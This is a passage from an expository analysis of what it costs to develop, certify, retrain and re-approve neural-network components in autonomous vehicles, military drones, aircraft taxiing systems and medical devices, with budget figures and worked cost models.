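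Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in 2022 after failing to find other investors. According to Fortune (2022), Argo had more than 2,000 workers that July, and Ford recorded a $2.7 billion loss on its investment. That figure is the amount by which Ford wrote down the value of its stake. It excludes Volkswagen's losses and does not measure what Argo spent.

Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, estimated that the whole industry had invested more than $100 billion in highly automated driving and said that "no one has a profitable business model at scale" (quoted in CUNY's *Ford moves ahead with aggressive electric vehicle goals*, 2022). He did not say where the estimate came from, and he was explaining a decision to leave the business.

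Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reports a funding round that valued Waymo at $126 billion, with $13 billion reportedly coming from Alphabet. The round shows that investors expect robotaxis to become profitable, but the money is for future growth, so it cannot be compared with Cruise's past losses.

These totals include research, vehicles, daily operations and failed plans, and the companies did not have to get a federal authority to approve a learned component. The totals therefore don't measure the cost of certification, and dividing Cruise's $10 billion by the number of its neural networks would not give a meaningful cost per network.

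### The budget for Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force's drone programme looks like a better source for a military price, because Congress approves its budget each year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* reports that the service had spent almost $1.91 billion developing the drones since fiscal 2024. For fiscal 2027, the Air Force requested another $1.37 billion for research and development. Military Times' *From prototypes to production* (2026) puts the previous year's figure at $827 million. The Air Force also requested $996.5 million to buy aircraft and initial spare parts, and $150 million towards purchases in 2028.

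The development money pays for much more than learned software. HigherGov's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a summary of the budget line, lists autonomy together with prototypes, weapon systems, integration, test facilities and staff. It gives no separate amount for autonomy and notes that contract details are classified.

Plans for the programme have also changed quickly. Figures in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* add up to about $8.9 billion in planned development funding for fiscal 2025 to 2029, but the Air Force drew up that plan before it chose the production designs. Based on the Congressional Research Service's figures, the $789.4 million that HigherGov lists for fiscal 2026 already includes $678 million that Congress provided through a separate law, so adding the two amounts would count the $678 million twice.

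The price of the autonomy software may eventually become known, because the U.S. Air Force buys it separately from the aircraft. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists six companies that can compete for software licences over six years. Three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, won the first six-month round, and the Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. A supplier receives the full licence fee only if its software gives crews a useful combat capability.

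Even a published licence fee would not be enough to estimate the cost of development. Collins told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its software reflects nearly a decade of investment, much of which came before the current contracts. The fee would also cover any handwritten planning and communication code supplied with the learned components. Since the Air Force declares its own aircraft airworthy, the fee would not show what a civil authority would require.

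The Air Force hoped to pay $30 million or less for each drone, about a third of the price of an F-35, and an official says it is beating that goal. Buyers should check whether such a price includes the mission software, because comparing the price of the aircraft alone with that of a crewed fighter leaves out part of what replaces the pilot.

### When learning can be cheaper

A network can be cheap to develop if the correct answers already exist. The ACAS Xu networks are far smaller than the lookup table they imitate, and the table supplied every label for free. Developers could therefore avoid collection and labelling, the two largest data costs in the TaxiNet estimate. They would still have to compare the cost of assuring the network with the cost of adding memory or storing the table more efficiently.

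Training may also replace years of adjusting rules by hand. A conventional program can look for a centreline by its colour, width and straightness, but engineers have to adjust it for worn paint, wet concrete and low sun, and a rule that helps in one case can make another worse. If three engineers spent four years on this, it would cost about $3.2 million, slightly more than collecting and labelling the images in the TaxiNet estimate. Training would be cheaper only if the other costs were similar, and the conventional program would be easier to trace to its requirements.

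That comparison can be made for TaxiNet, because Cofer's team used conventional image processing to find the centreline for one of its monitors. A developer should test such a program on the same runways before paying for a network. If the program keeps the aircraft within 1.5 m of the line, a network would add little benefit.

For other tasks, no adequate conventional program exists. Nobody has written rules that reliably recognise pedestrians in every kind of clothing, posture and light, so there is no conventional program whose cost can be compared with the network's. The alternative is a person, so a fair comparison includes that person's wages and mistakes.

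Suppose a robotaxi works 5,000 hours a year and saves $25 an hour in wages, or $125,000 a year. A fleet of 10,000 cars would take eight years to recover $10 billion in development costs, not counting the cost of remote staff, sensors or further development. A fleet of 950 cars, the number that Cruise recalled in 2023, would take 84 years. Spending this much on development therefore makes sense only for a very large fleet, while a small operator can hire drivers without the upfront cost.

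TaxiNet's $7.1 million likewise works out at $7,100 per aircraft for a fleet of 1,000, but $710,000 for a fleet of ten. Automatic taxiing saves no wages while a pilot remains on board. An airline that wanted to remove the pilot would need approval to automate every other task the pilot performs, and would save no wages until the last one was approved.

The job description may omit some of those tasks. Neogi asks what people contribute to a function's safety before a network replaces them. A taxiing pilot also notices baggage carts, hears other crews on the radio and can question an odd instruction from the tower. TaxiNet does none of this, so its cost should be compared only with the cost of steering.

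## Estimating what it costs to keep a learned component approved in service

The estimated $7.1 million for TaxiNet pays for approving one version of the network under one list of conditions. If an airport later covers dark asphalt with pale concrete, the network may misjudge the centreline even though its code and weights are unchanged. Sustainment is everything needed to keep a system working, updated and approved after it enters service. For a learned component, that includes detecting such a drop in accuracy, retraining the network and convincing the authority that the new version is safe.

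### How accuracy falls when the code stays the same

Cruickshank and Kohtz (2023), two US Army officers, explain in *Acquiring Maintainable AI-Enabled Systems* that a network learns correlations from its training data. A vehicle detector trained in towns can therefore fail in open country because the background is different. A new sensor can also make it fail, and an enemy can make it fail deliberately. Commanders may also want the network to recognise a new type of vehicle, which requires more training.

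The US Navy has this problem with underwater drones that search for mines, because a mine on sand looks different from one among rocks or debris. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in 2024, in a story carried by gCaptain, that the networks have to adapt to each ocean and to an adversary's changing tactics. According to Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, software developed for uniform seabeds performs worse in coastal water full of marine life.

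Some shifts in the input data do no harm. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to read digits rotated by up to 10°. It read every digit correctly at 10° to 20°, but only 22% at 90° to 120°. An operator who adds a runway must test the network on labelled images from that runway to find out which of these cases it resembles.

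Conventional software also needs patches, but a change of surface doesn't affect the steering formula, which still returns 0.07 for an error of 2 m and 5°. Conventional image processing is more vulnerable to changes in the surroundings. A rule that detects a yellow line fails if the airport paints the line white, but an engineer can find "yellow" in the code and change it.

### A cost model for an armoured brigade

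In *Planning for AI Sustainment*, Cruickshank and Kohtz (2024) estimate the yearly cost of maintaining a system's networks:

*C* = Σₘ Σᵢ ( *s*ₘᵢ × Σₜ *h*ₘᵢₜ )

Here *s* is the hourly cost of someone with the skill to do task *i* on model *m*, and *h* is the number of hours the task takes at event *t*. For example, a retraining that takes 32 hours at $60 an hour costs $1,920. The formula adds up all such costs.

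The worked example is a single network that recognises threats in images from a sensor on tanks or drones. Each year, a brigade takes it to a training centre once and uses it in one or two large exercises. Vehicle crews send data at least every 24 hours to brigade headquarters, where two people monitor and retrain the network. Contractors replace the model with a newer one once a year.

Contractors can do all the work, or, in a hybrid arrangement, soldiers can do everything except the yearly renewal. In the hybrid, a captain retrains the network and a staff sergeant does the monitoring and labelling. Cruickshank and Kohtz base the soldiers' hourly rates on median military salaries, plus $5 for the captain's training and $4 for the staff sergeant's. The table is based on the assumptions that these rates come to $45 and $28, and that there are two exercises a year.

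| Task | Training centre | Each exercise | Contractors only, per year | Hybrid, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 40 hours at $80 | 32 hours at $60 | $7,040 | $4,680 |
| Collecting and labelling data | 320 hours at $75 | 120 hours at $40 | $33,600 | $15,680 |
| Monitoring the data | 160 hours at $80 | 80 hours at $60 | $22,400 | $8,960 |
| Monitoring the model | 160 hours at $80 | 80 hours at $60 | $22,400 | $8,960 |
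| Renewal and certification | 180 hours at $120, once a year | – | $21,600 | $21,600 |
| **Total** | | | **$107,040** | **$59,880** |

With only one exercise, the totals fall to $90,720 and $50,600. The hybrid column excludes some extra contractor help for labelling, which the officers allow for.

The table implies a saving of about $943,000 over 20 years before inflation, close to the officers' figure of slightly more than $1 million per brigade. For nine brigades, which start and stop using the system in stages, the officers estimate $30.2 million with contractors only and $18.6 million with the hybrid. The contractor-only estimate works out at about $180,000 per brigade per year, well above the total in the table. Inflation explains part of the difference, and the extra retraining that the scenario allows during exercises may explain more.

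Cruickshank and Kohtz say in their slides that maintaining the network could account for a third of the sensor system's total sustainment cost if contractors did all the work. They based the hardware and software costs on estimates for similar equipment, not on records of a system in service.

The estimate's biggest omission is re-approval by an authority. Renewal takes 180 hours and costs $21,600, which includes testing the new model, teaching staff to maintain it and certifying its safety and ethical use. The officers warn that the $21,600 "could vary wildly", because nobody had yet done all these tasks together for such a system. The estimate also includes no approval for retraining between renewals, so a retrained network returns to the vehicles after 32 to 40 hours of work. That may be acceptable if a crew checks every threat the network reports, but not for TaxiNet, which steers the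 aircraft.

### One update from start to finish

Suppose ten aircraft with TaxiNet each taxi for 2,000 hours a year at an airport that has just resurfaced its runway. The monitor used to stop an aircraft once every 20 hours of taxiing, and now does so every 6 hours. An update would go through these steps:

1. Engineers notice the decline. The fleet taxis for about 55 hours a day, so stops rise from about three a day to nine, which they should spot within days.
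2. They look for the cause, starting with the camera and its lens.
3. They collect images of the new surface and label them.
4. They retrain the network on old and new images together. Training on the new ones alone could make it forget the old surface, a problem that engineers call catastrophic forgetting.
5. They run the old and new versions on the same test images and look for abilities that the network has lost. Such a loss is a regression.
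6. They repeat the closed-loop tests in the simulator and on the runway.
7. They revise the safety case, and the authority reviews it.
8. They install the new version on one or two aircraft, watch the results, and keep the old version ready in case they need to go back.

The decline in this example undermines the safety argument, which allowed the network to trigger the backup once every ten hours. The network now triggers it every six hours. If the monitor and brakes fail once in 10,000 demands, that rate leads to a failure every 60,000 hours on average, short of the 100,000-hour target. The operator would have to restrict TaxiNet or turn it off until engineers corrected it.

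Engineers can count stops, but they will miss errors too small to trigger the monitor, because nobody measures the aircraft's true position during normal service. The cause of a stop can also be unclear. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a mismatch between prediction and observation may come from changed surroundings, a faulty sensor or an attack. Retraining the network on images from a dirty lens would be the wrong correction.

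An average score can hide regressions. If the old network gets 9,500 of 10,000 test images right and the new one gets 9,600, the update may have corrected 100 errors and caused none, or corrected 400 and caused 300. Finding out which happened requires comparing the results image by image. If the 300 new errors are all on images of rain at dusk, the new version may be more dangerous.

Retesting on the same images gradually fits a network to them, so a team that releases twelve updates a year also needs a regular supply of new test images.

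### Why retraining is harder to confine than a patch

Before changing conventional software, engineers do a change impact analysis, tracing the requirements, functions and tests that the change affects. If they lower the limit in the taxiing aircraft's stopping rule from 1.5 m to 1.4 m, they can list every function that uses the stop command and rerun the tests for those functions. A small change often affects only a few functions, although the analysis can miss indirect effects, such as stronger encryption delaying messages elsewhere in the aircraft.

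Correcting a network's output for one input can make its output for another input wrong. In the two-unit network used earlier to illustrate a proof, the steering command *y* = max(0, 2*x* + 1) − max(0, 2*x* − 1) − 1 stays between −1 and 1 for every centreline position *x*. Suppose retraining changes the first 2 to 2.2 so that the network steers slightly harder near the middle. At *x* = 0.2, the command rises from 0.40 to 0.44, as intended. At the right edge, where *x* = 1, it rises from 1 to 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1.

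Retraining normally changes most of a network's weights, but developers can limit the effect by freezing some. If they retrain only the weights that combine the last units into a heading estimate, the distance estimate for any given image stays exactly the same. But the aircraft may follow a different path and the camera may take different images, so the developers still have to repeat the closed-loop tests.

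A written contract between the network and the rest of the system offers more protection. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests that an update that keeps to its contract may need only local re-assurance. If tests show that the new TaxiNet still estimates distance to within 0.5 m and heading to within 1.5°, the analysis of the steering formula remains valid. But if developers replace it with a network that steers directly, several later steps in the safety argument fail. No principled rules yet exist for deciding how much of the old evidence still applies in each case.

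*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists other changes that can invalidate an approval, including sensor recalibration, new firmware, different payloads and new users. Minor changes may need only selected tests, but giving a robot more physical power or a new task may require a fresh evaluation.

Some developers instead set numerical triggers for recertification. For Air Sight, which finds vehicles in aerial images, Sridhar and colleagues require recertification if accuracy drops below a threshold or if the data or the network's design change by more than 30%. Such a limit is easy to check but can miss a dangerous shift. For example, if a taxiing network fails half the time in rain at dusk and never in other conditions, an increase in rain at dusk from 1% to 5% of taxiing raises the overall failure rate from 0.5% to 2.5%, though the overall mix of conditions changes little.

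### Adding re-approval to the formula

Cruickshank and Kohtz's formula can include re-approval if the yearly cost is split into monitoring, *F*, and a cost for each of *n* updates. Each update has a technical cost, *U*, and a re-approval cost, *A*:

*C* = *F* + *n*(*U* + *A*)

The next estimate applies this to TaxiNet. It uses the same prices as the development estimate, and its quantities are also guesses. In a limited re-approval, the authority accepts the old evidence about the monitor and brakes because they haven't changed. In a full re-approval, the developers repeat all the original simulation, physical tests and approval work.

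| Cost of one update | Limited re-approval | Full re-approval |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling 10,000 images | $0.04 million | $0.04 million |
| Retraining and comparing versions | $0.06 million (50 person-days) | $0.06 million (50 person-days) |
| Closed-loop simulation | $0.12 million (100 person-days) | $0.60 million (500 person-days) |
| Physical tests | $0.06 million (30 hours) | $1.06 million (530 hours) |
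| Safety case and review | $0.12 million (100 person-days) | $0.60 million (500 person-days) |
| **Total** | **$0.40 million** | **$2.36 million** |

The first two rows make up *U*, and the other three make up *A*. Monitoring adds 200 person-days a year, or $0.24 million, however many updates there are.

| Updates per year | No re-approval | Limited re-approval | Full re-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
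| 1 | $0.34 million | $0.64 million | $2.6 million |
| 4 | $0.64 million | $1.8 million | $9.7 million |
| 12 | $1.4 million | $5.0 million | $28.6 million |

At four updates a year with limited re-approval, four years of sustainment cost slightly more than the original development. Twelve full re-approvals a year would be impractical because they would require 6,360 hours of test taxiing, enough to occupy three aircraft all year.

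Limited re-approval depends on the monitor being as reliable with the new network as with the old. The old tests of the monitor are not enough if retraining makes the network fail in conditions where the monitor also fails. Neither kind of re-approval lets the new version count the failure-free hours that the previous version accumulated.

Conventional corrections are usually cheaper. At the earlier level C rates of $30 to $80 a line, a 100-line change would cost $3,000 to $8,000. A real release has fixed costs, but even at ten times that price it would cost at most a fifth as much as the limited update. The steering formula also would not need to change each time an airport resurfaced a runway.

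Re-approval would also reduce the hybrid's percentage savings in the Army comparison. If each of the brigade's three yearly retrainings needed a 100-day review, the reviews would add $360,000 a year. The hybrid would still save about $47,000, but that would be 10% of the total instead of 44%. An Army planner should therefore decide which updates need approval before choosing who retrains the network.

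An operator can also wait to retrain, provided the network still meets its safety target. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) explains that this decision is hard because the operator has few examples of the new conditions, does not know how far performance will fall, and has to weigh the cost of retraining against the cost of errors. If TaxiNet stopped the aircraft every 12 hours instead of every 20, and each stop cost $500 in delays, a $400,000 update would take about 14 months to pay for itself, and the airport might resurface the runway again before then.

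### Agreeing changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get approval for some updates before making them by submitting a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and the manufacturer then doesn't need a new submission for each change made according to the plan.

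Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease, was updated this way. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and avoiding false alarms. Developers made sure that no patient's data appeared in more than one dataset, and checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

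Keeping the original targets matters because if each update only had to come within one percentage point of the previous version, accuracy could drop by twelve points in a year of monthly updates without any update failing.

A plan for TaxiNet could allow retraining on new images from approved runways, with the same camera and network design. Unlike Fibresolve, TaxiNet steers, so the plan would also need pass marks for closed-loop tests. If the plan cut the work on the safety case and review from 100 person-days to 20 for each update, it would save about $0.1 million per update. A plan that took 250 person-days to write and agree would pay for itself by the fourth update.

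*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that such plans do not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. They also cover only changes that someone has foreseen, so an enemy's new camouflage might fall outside the plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts plans for only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%.

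Civil aviation has no established equivalent. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that an EASA manager thought an AI system for detecting other aircraft might be approved in early 2026, with continuous safety assessment in service. EASA's September overview of its AI work does not mention this approval.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted a worldwide regulation on automated driving in June 2026. The regulation uses reports from cars in service, which suits a changing product, but the UN working group listed system updates as a subject for future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*.

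### Starting small, and learning in service

Approval can also begin with narrow conditions and expand as evidence accumulates. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) calls this dynamic certification. A drone might first fly only over rural areas in daylight, then at night or over towns if its record is good. The authority could withdraw permissions if performance declines or new risks appear.

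Starting with one runway instead of six would cut TaxiNet's original 777,600 images to 129,600, and the cost of collecting and labelling them from $2.9 million to $0.5 million. This would only postpone much of the spending, and each added runway would need another approval. But the developers could stop early if the system proved disappointing, and aircraft in service could photograph new conditions at little extra cost.

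Continual learning goes further by letting a network change while it is in use. Goodman and colleagues, who work at a US Navy aviation centre, hope to use it to track aircraft on carrier decks. Their design keeps two sets of weights, one in use and one that learns from new images. The software can switch to the new weights only if those weights meet safety and performance standards, and a monitor uses stored test images to check for forgetting. Operators can choose whether a person must approve each switch.

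The experiments used rotated digits rather than carrier decks. Retraining helped when the digits changed slowly but made no significant difference when they changed quickly. This is weak evidence about how fast a network can adapt, because each result averages only three runs and the step sizes for "slow" and "fast" overlap. The software also never receives the correct answers in service, so it has to estimate the network's accuracy from its confidence, and a confident mistake could enter the training data. The design includes a component that would certify future behaviour, but Goodman and colleagues left the experiments on certification for later. *Towards Safe World Models* likewise finds little direct evidence for automatic re-certification and warns that successful adaptation doesn't show that the system is still safe after the update.

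### What the Pentagon has agreed to pay

The clearest spending figures for 2025 and 2026 are for the Navy's mine-hunting drones. Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai — AMMO* describes the work as monitoring networks in use, retrieving data from the drones, retraining the networks, and validating the results before redeployment. In 2024 the unit's contracts with five companies had a ceiling of $7.5 million. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported a further award to one of them, Domino Data Lab. Stone's *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (2026) reported that the Navy gave Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million in April 2026.

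The increase does not show that each update has become more expensive, because the programme has expanded beyond mines, the largest figures are upper limits, and the contracts cover both development and upkeep. Domino says it has cut the time for an update from as much as six months to days, although Bloomberg had already reported in 2024 that it had fallen from six months to less than a week.

Labelling is a larger expense. In September 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, awarded a labelling contract worth up to $708.3 million over seven years (Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025)). NGA describes the contract as its largest labelling effort so far, and part of it supports computer vision in the Maven programme. At the $40 an hour that Cruickshank and Kohtz assume, the full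 amount would pay for nearly 18 million hours of labelling. The labels can be used for new networks as well as existing ones, so the contract does not show the cost of sustainment separately, just as the F-35's $1.6 trillion estimate does not show the cost of software.

None of these sums includes a published price for re-approval. The two news reports on the mine-hunting drones describe faster updates but not the tests a retrained network must pass. Sailors review the images the drones send back, but they may never see a mine the network has missed.
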